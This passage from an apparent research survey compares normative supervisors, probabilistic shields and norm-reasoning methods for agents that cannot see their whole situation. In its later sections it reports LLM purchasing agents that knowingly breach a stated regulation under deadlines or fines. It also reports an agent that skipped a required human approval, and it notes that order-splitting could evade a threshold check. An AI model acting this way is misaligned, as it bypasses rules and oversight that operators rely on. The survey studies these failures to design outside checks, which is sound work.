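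The comparison changes if the robot may keep listening after a noise. The best plan is then worth about 3.2. The robot still gives up if the first reading is "noise", but it listens again if a "noise" comes after a "quiet", and it enters only after at least three "quiet" readings. Its chance of a violation is about 0.3%, so the plan meets the 1% bound even if the bound isn't imposed. But if the penalty for a wrongful entry were 50 instead of 100, the robot would enter after two "quiet" readings in a row, and its chance of a violation would exceed 1%.

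Limiting the risk of each action does not guarantee a limit on the risk of the whole plan. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that standard probabilistic shields fail to keep the total probability of reaching a bad state below a chosen value, and develops shields that do. These shields are for agents that can fully observe the state.

### Norms about sequences of actions

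In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Behavioral Norms*, Nickles and Rettinger (2009) propose building norms into the POMDP itself, which they expect to be more efficient than consulting a norm base at every step. They write the norms in a logic of actions, where an action is forbidden if performing it always leads to a state marked as undesirable. To ban a single action, they use the penalty method, giving the action a negative reward in every state.

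The logic can also forbid a sequence. Suppose a hospital robot must not collect soiled linen twice and then enter the kitchen, although each of these actions is permitted by itself. Nickles and Rettinger consider three ways to enforce such a norm:

- Remove the forbidden path from the finished policy. The robot then collects two loads of linen and stops outside the kitchen, because nothing prevented it from starting the sequence.
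- Lower the value of the beliefs that the forbidden sequence leads to while the planner is still searching. The value of a belief includes what comes after it, so the robot can learn not to collect the second load.
- Represent the policy as a small machine whose nodes each stand for an action, and lower the values of the node where the sequence ends. The next round of the search should then produce a policy closer to compliance.

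They find the first method unsatisfactory and say that the last would need extensive experiments. The second has a problem because a belief describes the present state, not what the robot has done. If a permitted route leads to the same belief as a forbidden one, lowering that belief's value penalises both routes. To avoid this, the state would have to record how much of the sequence the robot has completed, as it does with restraining bolts.

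Nickles and Rettinger also use certain knowledge to correct beliefs. Given a rule that a statement holds after some action, the agent sets the probability of every state where the statement is false to zero and rescales the rest. For example, if a lock opens only when the room behind it is empty, a robot that has opened the lock can rule out an occupant, which no number of "quiet" microphone readings could do. But a mistaken rule is dangerous, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. If the lock is faulty, the robot will keep believing that the room is empty whatever its microphone picks up, unless its model allows for somebody coming in later.

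The proposal has no implementation, and it treats all norms as equally important.

### Severity levels for a team of agents

Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, went further and built a planner. Their model, the normative decentralised POMDP, is for a team whose members each see only part of the situation and act on their own observations. The example is a harbour with a restricted area, which a drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat protect under five norms:

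1. A drone must monitor the area.
2. If no drone is monitoring it, a helicopter must.
3. If the team detects an unauthorised boat, at least one agent must intercept it.
4. If nobody intercepts it, somebody must report it to headquarters.
5. Drones must not reveal their location.

Norms 2 and 4 are contrary-to-duty obligations. The designers say which violations are worse, without giving numbers. Violating norm 3 or 4 is worse than violating norm 2, which is worse than violating norm 1 or 5.

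A program uses this to work out which of two situations, A and B, is preferable. It ignores the violations they share. A is better if B has at least one violation that A lacks, and each violation found only in A is less severe than some violation found only in B. The program turns these comparisons into ranks, from 1 for full compliance to 15 for violating all five norms.

For example, if the drone intercepts the boat while the helicopter monitors the area, the team violates norms 1 and 5, and the situation has rank 3. If the drone keeps monitoring and the team only reports the boat, the team violates only norm 3, but the situation has rank 6. A filter that counted violations would choose the second option.

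A plan passes through many situations, so the planner also has to compare whole courses of events. Gasparini and colleagues show that adding up the ranks gives bad results:

| Course of events | Ranks of its three states | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6, 1 | 8 |
| B | 4, 4, 1 | 9 |
| C | 4, 3, 3 | 10 |

A has the best sum, although it is the only one that includes a state of rank 6. The planner therefore compares the number of visits to the worst rank first and moves to the next rank only to break a tie. By this rule C is best, because it avoids rank 6 and visits rank 4 only once. Formally, a state of rank i has a penalty of ε^(m − i), where m is the worst rank and ε is an arbitrarily small positive number, so one visit to a worse rank outweighs any number of visits to better ones.

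This saves the designer from deciding how many revealed drones are as bad as one missed boat. The drawback appears when outcomes are uncertain, because the planner minimises the expected number of visits to the worst rank before it considers anything else. It will therefore accept any number of lesser violations to reduce that number even slightly. If wrongful entry ranked as more severe than a late package, the robot in the room example would never go in, like the Pac-Man that stayed in its starting position.

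### How the planner works

Finding the best plan for such a team takes too long, so Gasparini and colleagues adapted an approximate method that builds plans backwards. It starts with plans for the last step, uses them to build plans for the last two steps, and so on, keeping only the two best plans at each stage.

A plan tells each agent which shorter plan to follow after each observation, possibly with some randomness. A series of linear programs, which are optimisation problems that computers solve quickly, sets these probabilities:

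1. Hold the plans of all agents but one fixed.
2. Choose the remaining agent's probabilities so as to reduce expected visits to the worst rank as far as possible.
3. Do the same for the next rank, under the constraint that the ranks already dealt with must not get worse.
4. Continue through the ranks. The faster, "greedy" version stops at the first rank where some violations remain.
5. Move on to the next agent, and repeat until nobody's plan changes.

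In the result, no agent can improve matters by changing its plan alone, though the team might do better if several changed together.

The planner also has to choose which beliefs to plan for, since there are infinitely many. It first solves an easier version of the problem in which every agent sees everything, and uses the solution to estimate how bad each reachable state is. It then keeps the states with the largest expected harm, weighted by the chance of reaching them, and plans for a belief made up of these "most critical states".

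In the tests, an agent notices an unauthorised boat in its area with probability 0.15, or 0.75 if it is monitoring. An interception takes two time steps and succeeds 80% of the time. Each plan covers 20 steps, and the table shows average planning times over 20 runs.

| Agents and boats | Single linear program, usual choice of beliefs | Greedy series, most critical states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 3 boats | 32 s | 24 s |
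| 3 agents, 2 boats | 185 s | 80 s |
| 3 agents, 3 boats | 7,609 s | 3,236 s |

Gasparini and colleagues report that the new choice of beliefs made no significant difference to the quality of the plans. That is hard to reconcile with their figures for three agents and two boats, where the new choice did better on average by far more than the spread between runs. The plans were much better than random ones, but that is a low standard, and nobody knows how close they came to the best possible plan. The hardest case, with three agents in two areas, took 54 minutes, so the method is for planning in advance.

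The ranking handles contrary-to-duty obligations and norms of unequal seriousness, but the norms must not contradict each other, and no norm can override another as an exception. It also evaluates one state at a time, so, oddly, violating two equally serious norms at once counts as worse than violating them one after the other.

Gasparini and colleagues contrast their method with planners that limit a team's accumulated costs and discard every plan that exceeds the limits. When no plan stays within the limits, such a planner returns nothing, whereas a ranking still identifies the least bad plan.

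### Shields that track the possible states

Research on shields has taken the first route, restricting actions. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined a shield with deep reinforcement learning for agents that can't see the whole state. Their shield ignores probabilities and tracks only the "belief support" B, the set of states that are still possible. After action a and observation o, the new set is

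B′ = { s′ : action a can lead from some state in B to s′, and s′ can produce o }

Suppose a robot knows that it is at door 1 or door 2, and that there is an open lift shaft to the east of door 2. The shield forbids it to move east, however unlikely it is to be at door 2. If the robot reads a 1 on the door, only one state remains possible and the shield allows the move.

A belief's support is the set of states to which it gives nonzero probability. A support is "winning" if, starting from it, some policy is certain to avoid all bad states and reaches a goal with probability 1. Whether a belief is winning therefore depends only on its support. The shield permits an action only if every support that could follow is also winning. The set of winning supports is the counterpart of the winning region W for an agent that can't see the state. The designer has to know which transitions are possible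 but not how probable they are.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six small grid worlds, where an agent had to dodge robots it could not always see, for example, or cross a maze of traps without knowing where it had started. The figures are averages over the six worlds, with 5,000 episodes and at most one violation in each episode:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
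|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

An agent can thus learn most of the shield's restrictions, but only the shield rules out violations. In one of the worlds, the agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked two directions that might have led to a collision, and the agent chose to scan, which reduced the number of possible states. The shield did not require the scan, but blocking the risky moves made scanning more attractive.

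*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) builds shields into POMCP, a planner that chooses each action by simulating many possible futures. On large POMDPs, the shielded planner met safety requirements that the unshielded one did not, and the shield hardly affected planning time.

The number of possible supports grows very quickly with the number of states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore divides a problem into parts, computes a shield for each and permits only the actions that all the shields permit. The parts can be regions of a map or separate concerns, such as avoiding collisions and not running out of fuel. For a maze with 257 states, this cut the computing time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. For a larger game with 49,235 states, computing a single shield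 timed out, but computing the divided one took 4,601 seconds.

### When some risk is unavoidable

Such a shield rejects a whole plan if any violation is possible, so it would never let the robot enter the room.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, bring the probabilities back. They start with an ordinary shield, which lists the safe actions Ω(s) for each state s, and add up the probability of the states in which an action is safe:

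φ(a, b) = sum of b(s) over all states s where a is in Ω(s)

Their shield admits an action if φ(a, b) is at least a threshold β. Because a sensor's error rates are not known exactly, the shield calculates an interval for each rate from a limited set of test readings. φ(a, b) must then reach the threshold under every belief consistent with these intervals and with what the agent has done and observed.

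Suppose tests show only that the microphone reports "quiet" between 15% and 25% of the time when the room is occupied, and between 85% and 95% of the time when it is empty. After two "quiet" readings, the probability that someone is in the room lies between 1.1% and 3.6%. If the robot may enter only when the room is at least 97% likely to be empty, a shield that relied on the single estimate of 2.1% would let it in, but this shield would keep it out because the probability of an occupant could be as high as 3.6%.

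The guarantee covers a limited number of steps. If the intervals contain the true rates and an action from Ω(s) never leaves the safe region, the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least β^H. With β = 0.95 and H = 20, this lower bound is about 36%, though the actual probability may be much higher.

Scarbro and Mangal ran each shield 200 times per setting in simulation. In TaxiNet, an aircraft has to follow the centre line of a runway using a camera whose readings are often wrong. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid of 49 cells with only three different observations. A run fails if the agent becomes unsafe and gets stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table shows each shield at the threshold that gave the fewest failures:

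| Shield | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One estimated belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| All consistent beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

Considering all consistent beliefs reduced failures in both tests, but in Obstacle it also reduced the share of runs that finished safely, from 32% to 14%. The 2022 type of shield, which tracks only possible states, did even worse. In TaxiNet it found no winning support and blocked almost every run from the start, and in Obstacle 98 to 99% of its runs got stuck. In a pole-balancing task where the observations nearly reveal the state, all the shields that could run performed about equally well. The full method was too slow for that task and for the largest test, with 344 states.

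### What a shield lacks

The 2022 shield does not distinguish between actions once the agent has left the winning region, and in several of the test worlds a violation ends the episode. The experiment ends when a run gets stuck, but a real aircraft halfway down a runway still has to do something. A normative supervisor would look for the least bad action or apply a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is an obligation that applies once another has been violated. For example, a robot that has just entered an occupied room needs to know that it should apologise, back out and close the door quietly.

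Conflicts between norms cause the same problem. If one shield forbids the fire escape route and another forbids the ward, a robot with no other way out has no permitted action. Shields do not rank norms, so they provide no basis for choosing which one to violate.

Exceptions are easier to handle with a shield, up to a point. If a robot may enter an occupied room when an alarm is sounding, the designer can leave the states with an alarm off the list of bad ones. But to exclude alarm tests from this exception, the designer has to include in each state whether a test is under way, revise the list and compute the shield again. In a defeasible theory, the designer adds one rule for tests and ranks it above the exception. The theory also records why entry was permitted, which a list of bad states does not.

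### Joining the parts

A full supervisor for the hospital robot would need a reasoner that settles exceptions and conflicts, a belief state, and a planner that looks several steps ahead. A limited search of the literature turned up no implemented system that joins all three. The search did not cover robot planners that combine answer set programming with POMDPs, so such a system may exist. The closest work has some of the parts:

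| System | Exceptions and conflicts | Uncertainty about facts | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | Conflicts, by weight | No | Yes |
| Engesser and Ciabattoni | Both, by weight | Yes, without probabilities | No |
| Gasparini and colleagues | Severity ranks only | Yes | Yes |
| Scarbro and Mangal | No | Yes | Through a safe region computed in advance |

Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic also allows norms about norms, such as a duty to forbid smoking wherever drinking is forbidden. Under the conditions that make their two counts of violations agree, a computer can translate the choice of an action into a standard optimisation problem that has fast solvers. But this covers only a single decision, so a planner would have to repeat the calculation for every belief the agent might reach.

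*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that plan while unsure which norms their society has. They assign a probability to each possible set of norms. They plan for rewards and prohibitions in one mode and for obligations in another, handling obligations in the order they arise. While planning for rewards, they ignore the cost of obligations that their actions may trigger later, so they can incur obligations they could have avoided.

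Scarbro and Mangal's method accepts any list of safe actions for each state, so a normative reasoner could supply that list. The Pac-Man supervisor's filter produces such a list, with exceptions and conflicts already settled. A designer could run the defeasible theory once for every state and let the shield calculate the probability that an action is permitted. To keep the guarantee, the designer would also have to remove actions that lead to dead ends.

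This would work for the room but not for the miners. Blocking a shaft is permitted only if the miners are in it, which has probability 0.5, and blocking neither is not permitted in any state. At a threshold of 0.5 or less, the shield lets the rescuers block either shaft and risk all ten lives, and at any higher threshold it forbids all three actions. To avoid this, the reasoner would have to apply some of its norms to the belief itself, such as the rule to block neither shaft if the miners' location is unknown.

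## Where the supervisor's facts and rules come from

A reasoner could supply a shield with a list of permitted actions, but the list is only as reliable as the facts and norms behind it. When a prover finds no violation, it has shown that the action complies with the formalised norms if the labels are true. The proof can't show that the labels are true or that the formalised norms match what people meant.

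### One norm, from words to actions

Suppose a shop uses a robot to collect customers' orders and take them to their cars. The shop wants it to obey the norm "do not steal". Using Alcaraz's constitutive norm for stealing, a designer would go through four stages:

1. Ordinary words: do not steal.
2. Regulative norm: F(steal).
3. Constitutive norm: taking an item and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the shop's manager.
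4. Labels and actions: a scanner reports what is in the basket, the till reports whether somebody has paid, and a map shows that driving through the exit takes the robot outside.

If the basket contains an unpaid item, the supervisor derives that the robot must not drive through the exit.

Errors can enter at each step after the first. The constitutive norm is too broad because it covers a customer who leaves without paying but settles her account every month. It is also too narrow because it does not cover a manager who takes a television home for himself. The labels can be wrong if the scanner misses a small item under a large one, or if the till still shows the previous customer's payment. The list of actions can also have gaps. If nobody has recorded that passing goods through a collection window takes them out of the shop, the filter will permit the robot to do it.

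In all these cases the prover reasons correctly. Testers won't find the errors if they count violations using the same labels. Only the game's own count showed the ghost missing from the Pac-Man supervisor's log. The shop would need a similar independent check, such as comparing the robot's log with a stock count.

### Extracting exceptions from behaviour

Most of the supervisors described so far use norm bases written by hand. Alcaraz argues that this limits how far such systems can scale, because exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, are even harder to list than the norms.

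Alcaraz's survey of automatic methods for identifying norms shows that each has a drawback. An agent that watches others can miss a prohibition if everybody obeys it, because there are no violations to observe. An agent that learns by trial and error has to break norms to discover them. Asking members of the community is safer but hard to implement. Other methods extract norms from documents. One tool that searched the bug reports of open-source software projects missed about a quarter of the norms (recall 0.74), and about a quarter of its results were not norms (precision 0.73). Some methods also can't distinguish a shared norm from a personal one.

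Alcaraz's own algorithm, ARIA, assumes that the norm is already known and looks for its exceptions. It produces the kind of argument graph that the judge uses in its debates:

1. It starts with a table of situations. Each row lists the facts and records whether somebody performed a particular action.
2. Each fact becomes an argument. The algorithm adds a "target" argument for the action and a special argument, λ, that can attack only the target.
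3. It searches for attacks between the arguments that reproduce the recorded behaviour. An argument that attacks λ supports the target.
4. For a new situation, it keeps only the arguments whose facts hold and computes the grounded extension. If the target is in the extension, the graph predicts the action.

For example, from records of drivers on a road where stopping is banned, ARIA might recover the arguments in the judge's taxi debate. "Taxi" would attack λ, so the graph would predict that a taxi stops. "Free parking space nearby" would attack "taxi" and cancel that prediction.

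But the table records what drivers do, which may differ from what the norm allows. If many drivers stop illegally when it rains, the algorithm could learn rain as an exception. Somebody still has to check the graph for such an argument and delete it, though this would be harder with a neural network.

Alcaraz compared ARIA with a standard classifier on benchmark datasets and examined the explanations from two of its variants. These tests measure how well a graph predicts recorded labels, but a graph can predict well and still contain exceptions that no court would accept. Alcaraz also evaluated ARIA and the judge separately, so the results don't show how an agent would behave if it learned from a judge that used extracted arguments.

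### Norms that people state and change

People can also state the norms themselves, but they rarely list every exception in advance, and they change their minds. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) developed a defeasible calculus for this problem in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*. In their example, Karli tells an AI agent what it may do with her medical information.

The agent stores each statement with its context, the behaviour it covers, and whether that behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible. It also needs a default for behaviour that Karli hasn't mentioned. Olson and colleagues suggest forbidding by default for sensitive acts such as sharing personal information, and permitting by default for simple ones such as walking. With a default of "forbidden", the calculus resolves conflicts like this:

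| Karli's statements | What the agent may share | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| First a ban on sharing her medical records, then permission to tell her husband her prescriptions | Her prescriptions, with her husband only | A later, narrower permission makes an exception |
| First a duty to tell her children about her health conditions, then a ban on sharing her medical records | Nothing | A later, broader ban cancels the earlier norm |
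| Permission to share her medical records and a ban on telling her husband her prescriptions, in either order | Everything except her prescriptions with her husband | A narrower ban always makes an exception |
| Permission to share her medical records and a ban on upsetting her husband, in either order | Her records, unless sharing them would upset him | Where the norms overlap, the ban wins |

Olson and colleagues prove these four results. They also prove that the calculus never yields both a permission and a prohibition for the same behaviour. Karli doesn't have to rank her norms, because the ranking follows from the order and breadth of her statements.

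This ranking is still a guess about what Karli wants. When she bans sharing her medical records, she may have forgotten about her children, or may want to exclude them too. The calculus applies the ban to them, which protects her privacy but can be dangerous. It treats a duty as a mere permission, since its norms only restrict the agent's plans and never give it a reason to act. Suppose Karli says the agent must tell paramedics about her penicillin allergy, and a year later bans sharing her medical records. By the second principle, the agent must now not tell the paramedics about the allergy.

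The calculus also depends on background knowledge. If the agent lacks the constitutive norm that prescriptions count as medical records, a later ban on sharing medical records won't cancel an earlier permission to share prescriptions. The agent then discloses information that Karli has forbidden it to share.

The researchers tested the calculus in SocialBot, a chat agent that learns users' preferences and which of them it may share. In one test, Plato says he likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his drink preferences with Socrates, and allows sharing his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot should refuse, because the ban takes precedence where the two norms overlap. It answered all 1,536 test dialogues correctly.

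The researchers built these dialogues to cover every combination of conflicts and supplied the correct answers themselves. The perfect score shows that the program follows the calculus and interprets simple sentences correctly, but not that real users would agree with the verdicts. The tests covered only one kind of action, and the calculus can't weigh the norms of several people against each other. SocialBot's refusals can also reveal that a preference is on record, because it replies "I don't know" when it has none and "I can't say" when it has one but isn't permitted to share it.

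### When the agent is a language model

An agent built on a language model acts by producing text, either messages to people or tool calls, which are structured commands to other software. A tool call that orders goods, for example, might have one field for the vendor and another for the price, and a supervisor can use these fields as labels. Messages are harder to supervise because there is no finite list of them to filter, so the supervisor has to judge each one as the agent proposes it. Something also has to determine whether a message counts as a promise, a disclosure or a recommendation.

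Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, argue that these agents lack explicit norms and that their messages have no guaranteed meaning. In their example, an agent has to make an appointment with somebody who is unavailable, and books one with somebody else. Every tool call may have succeeded, but the result is useless. They suggest starting with a conventional agent that has explicit goals, using language models only for specific parts of its work, and having the conventional agent check the results. This position paper reports no experiments.

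A designer can put the norm check outside the model or inside it. An outside supervisor can withhold an action regardless of what the model concludes. If the model is instead told to check itself, it applies the rules as part of its own reasoning, and nothing else stops the action if it reaches the wrong conclusion.

### A legal verifier outside the planner

An outside supervisor can itself consist of language models. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh (2025), in *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning*, built one to check whether plans for transferring personal data comply with Article 16 of Japan's data protection act. Under this article, a business may not use personal information beyond the stated purpose without the person's consent. Exceptions include uses that a law requires and uses that are necessary to protect somebody's life when consent is hard to obtain.

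The verifier examines each action in a plan. One agent interprets the law, another considers whether the business needs the data for its stated purpose, and a third assesses privacy risks. A coordinator then combines their analyses into a verdict. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with a single agent that did all the work, using GPT-3.5-turbo for both. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on 200 cases, 50 of each type:

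| Type of case | Single agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly within the stated purpose | 16% | 90% |
| Clearly beyond it, without consent | 100% | 100% |
| Beyond it, with consent | 48% | 58% |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 40% |
| All cases | 51% | 72% |

The single agent caught every clear violation, but it also rejected 84% of the clearly lawful transfers. The four agents corrected most of that bias. They took 6.67 times as long, about 9.3 seconds per case, and the comparison doesn't show whether a single agent given that much time would have done as well.

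In the consent cases, consent makes the transfer lawful under the researchers' own definition, so the errors were presumably lawful transfers that the verifier rejected. In a defeasible theory, one rule would let consent override the restriction, and the prover would apply it correctly every time. The system would still need to find out whether the person had consented, and a language model might help with that. On the ambiguous cases, both systems were right less than half the time. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, so current ones may well do better, but the verdict would still be a model's judgement rather than a proof.

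### Telling the model to check itself

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) puts the check inside the agent. A fixed block of text in the prompt tells the model to identify its intended action, review the rules and decide whether the action complies. The model must then proceed, correct the action or refer it to a human, and record its reasoning. The rules come from a separate store, so operators can change them without retraining or redeploying the agent.

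A test of this approach used agents that manage a supermarket's supply chain, and ran each of four scenarios ten times with different wording. The agents made the correct decision in 38 of the 40 runs, and the check added about 0.65 seconds per action. In both failures, the model retrieved the right rules and identified the conflict, but then gave the wrong verdict.

One of these failures involved a $45,000 order. The rules required human approval above $10,000, but in one run out of ten the agent did not refer the order to a human. A line of ordinary code comparing the two numbers would have caught the error.

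Bandara and colleagues claim that reasoning inside the agent makes it comply more robustly than outside enforcement does, because a model that understands a rule's purpose can apply it to new situations. Their evidence is a scenario in which a manipulated input led an agent to consider contacting an unverified supplier, and the agent usually switched to a verified one. But the rules already banned contact with any supplier outside a register, so software could have checked the name against the register. The evaluation doesn't compare the agent with an outside supervisor, and the researchers themselves recommend adding a deterministic layer where compliance must be certain.

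Self-checking is more attractive when the rules don't anticipate the situation. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, studied when simulated pedestrians should break traffic rules. Their architecture has four modules, which perceive the scene, assess it, decide whether to comply and carry out the decision. The assessment includes a "legitimacy" score from 1 to 100, which depends on three conditions:

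- Compliance would cause real harm.
- The violation is no greater than necessary.
- No compliant action would achieve the same result.

If the score is below a threshold, the agent must comply, however much it would gain by breaking the rule. "Legitimacy" here measures whether there is a good reason to violate a norm, whereas so far "legitimate" has described actions that the norms permit.

During a fire in a café, agents using GPT-4o broke traffic rules to escape at 81% of their opportunities, compared with 12% for ordinary simulated agents. The ordinary agents gave the fire an average importance of only 29 out of 100, so some of them queued at a red light. The next table shows other results with GPT-4o:

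| Behaviour | PAVE | PAVE without the threshold | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeyed a traffic officer | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Copied a jaywalker when late for a meeting | 4% | 39% | 58% |

The threshold helps, but it is only an instruction in the prompt, so the model can ignore it. A designer could compare the score with the threshold in ordinary code, though the score would still come from the model. Each agent's threshold depends on its personality, and risk-takers get lower ones. This makes sense for simulating people, but in a supervisor the threshold should depend on the norm.

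The officer's result is harder to interpret. The officer told people to hold back during the fire, and Yehia and colleagues count obedience as a success even when an agent's legitimacy score was above its threshold. Counting it that way is right if the officer knows of a danger ahead, but a mistaken officer could keep people near the fire. The simulation covers one small town with hand-written rules. GPT-4o-mini did worse, copying the jaywalker 10% of the time and obeying the officer 71% of the time.

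### A rule in the prompt under pressure

Many companies may write a rule into the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this with twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation for purchases over $1,000, and the models had to recommend a vendor for printer toner. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800, while the cheapest vendor with the required environmental certificate charged $5,200 and delivered more slowly.

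The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and the information about fines, and ran each request 25 times. Across the same twelve combinations, the share of recommendations for certified vendors ranged from 43.5% for one model to 89.5% for another. Neither a model's benchmark scores nor its developer's description of its training predicted its share.

These averages overstate how often the models broke a rule, because one of the three wordings stated that certification was not mandatory. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The figures for five of the models show how quickly this could change:

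| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine, urgent deadline | Same, plus an instruction to obey the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 9% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 0% | 8% |

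Mentioning a small fine made Gemini 3 Flash much less compliant. The $2,400 fine equalled the difference between the two prices, and an audit was unlikely, so breaking the rule was cheaper on average. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

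An urgent deadline reduced compliance more than any other kind of pressure. Without the extra instruction, it cut every model's compliance to 9% or less, and only Qwen recovered fully when the instruction was added. Averaged over nine kinds of pressure, the instruction raised Grok's compliance by 76 points but GLM's by only 7. Each combination had only 25 runs, so individual figures are uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, but the largest effects are much larger than that.

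In 96% of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its explanation but still recommended an uncertified vendor. This makes most violations easy for a reviewer to find, but reminding a model of a rule may not be enough to make it comply. A neutral request to double-check the answer often led models to correct a violation, though GLM tended to keep its violations and abandon its compliant answers.

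### What an outside check would add

Okamoto and colleagues recommend monitoring every transaction and sending rushed requests to human reviewers. A normative supervisor could monitor the transactions with one rule that forbids any order over $1,000 from a vendor without a certificate. A deadline would not change the prover's result, because the rule contains no condition about deadlines and the agent can't get an exception by arguing for one.

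The researchers didn't test such a supervisor, but their experiment suits one well, because anyone can verify whether a vendor has the certificate. Labelling would still be necessary, because the assistants gave their recommendations in chat messages. The researchers used another language model to extract each vendor's name. Two further models checked a sample and never both disagreed with the result. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and 12.7% of replies named no vendor, and a supervisor would need a rule for those.

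Even with a correct label, an agent could split a $2,800 order into three orders below $1,000, and each would pass unless the norm covered the total. For the data transfers, the supervisor would need to know whether a customer had consented. It should check the consent records rather than rely on the conversation, where an employee in a hurry could simply claim that the customer had agreed.

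## What supervisors can compute

A supervisor with correct facts and well-written norms still has to decide whether an action is permitted before the agent acts. It can check one action quickly, even against a large norm base, but finding the best plan for an agent that can't see the whole state is so hard that no exact method is likely to work on large problems.

### How to read a complexity result

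Complexity theory groups problems by how the work grows with the size n of the input. These are the main classes that matter here:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps.
- NP contains problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may mean searching through exponentially many candidates.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy includes questions such as "is there a choice that works against every possible response?"
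- PSPACE contains the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.
- EXP allows exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory.
- 2-EXP allows doubly exponential time. At n = 5, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is already over 4 billion.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Most researchers believe NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. EXP-complete problems provably have no such algorithm. Some problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time.

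These results describe the worst case, so a particular problem may be much easier. They also depend on how we measure the problem's size. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a hospital produce over a billion possible states, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states can be extremely slow relative to the number of facts.

### Checking one action

Propositional defeasible logic, whose rules contain no variables, is among the easier logics to compute with. Maher (2001) proved in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that the time needed to draw conclusions grows in proportion to the size of the theory. Defeasible deontic logic has the same property, so doubling the size of a norm base roughly doubles the time per run. Testing each action separately multiplies this time by the number of actions, but the total is still small.

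Rules with variables take more computation. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) presents a variant of defeasible logic for large theories. Reasoning in it also takes linear time without variables, but exponential time for arbitrary theories. A single rule about any position of Pac-Man and any position of a ghost stands for one propositional rule per pair of squares, or 48,400 rules in a maze of 220 squares. A rule about two ghosts would stand for over 10 million. The Pac-Man supervisor avoids this by generating rules only for the squares that matter at each step.

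Adam and Eiter had the same difficulty with their Gardener game, because their solver has to compare the agent's position with each frog's. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, one rule that makes this comparison expands into 100 million rules for every time step. If the program stores columns and rows separately, it needs only 10,000 rules to compare columns and another 10,000 to compare rows. This is just as accurate, because the agent and a frog share a cell exactly when their columns and rows both match.

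In argumentation, the difficulty of the computation depends on which extension the supervisor uses. The grounded extension can be computed in polynomial time. The computation runs in rounds, each accepting at least one new argument, so n arguments need at most n rounds. For preferred extensions, deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one is NP-complete, and deciding whether it belongs to all of them is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

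Suppose a debate consists of 30 separate pairs of arguments, and the two arguments in each pair attack each other. The debate has 2³⁰ preferred extensions, over a billion, because each extension contains exactly one argument from every pair. The grounded extension is empty, and a computer finds it immediately. Grounded semantics saves time here by leaving all 30 disputes undecided, so the supervisor still needs a ranking or a default to settle them.

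### Choosing which arguments to reveal

Alcaraz's judge relies on each stakeholder's model to put forward every argument the facts support, but a company that wanted to win the debate might hold some back. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) studies debates in which two players know the same facts and each must decide which of their private rules to reveal.

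One of their examples is a courtroom exchange. Investigators have found the accused's ID card near the victim, and the accused says somebody stole it. Later the accused claims to have been at "facility A" at the time of the murder. But nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so the alibi undermines the theft story.

A formal example works the same way. The facts are a, d and f, and the proponent wants to prove b. The players have these private rules:

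- Proponent: a ⇒ b, d ⇒ c, c ⇒ b
- Opponent: c ⇒ e, and e, f ⇒ ¬b

If the proponent reveals only a ⇒ b, the opponent can't establish c and so has no reply, and the proponent wins. If the proponent reveals all three rules, those rules establish c. The opponent then derives e and uses it to argue for ¬b, which blocks b. In another of the paper's examples, the proponent loses by revealing one rule and wins by revealing everything, so neither revealing as little as possible nor revealing everything is a safe strategy.

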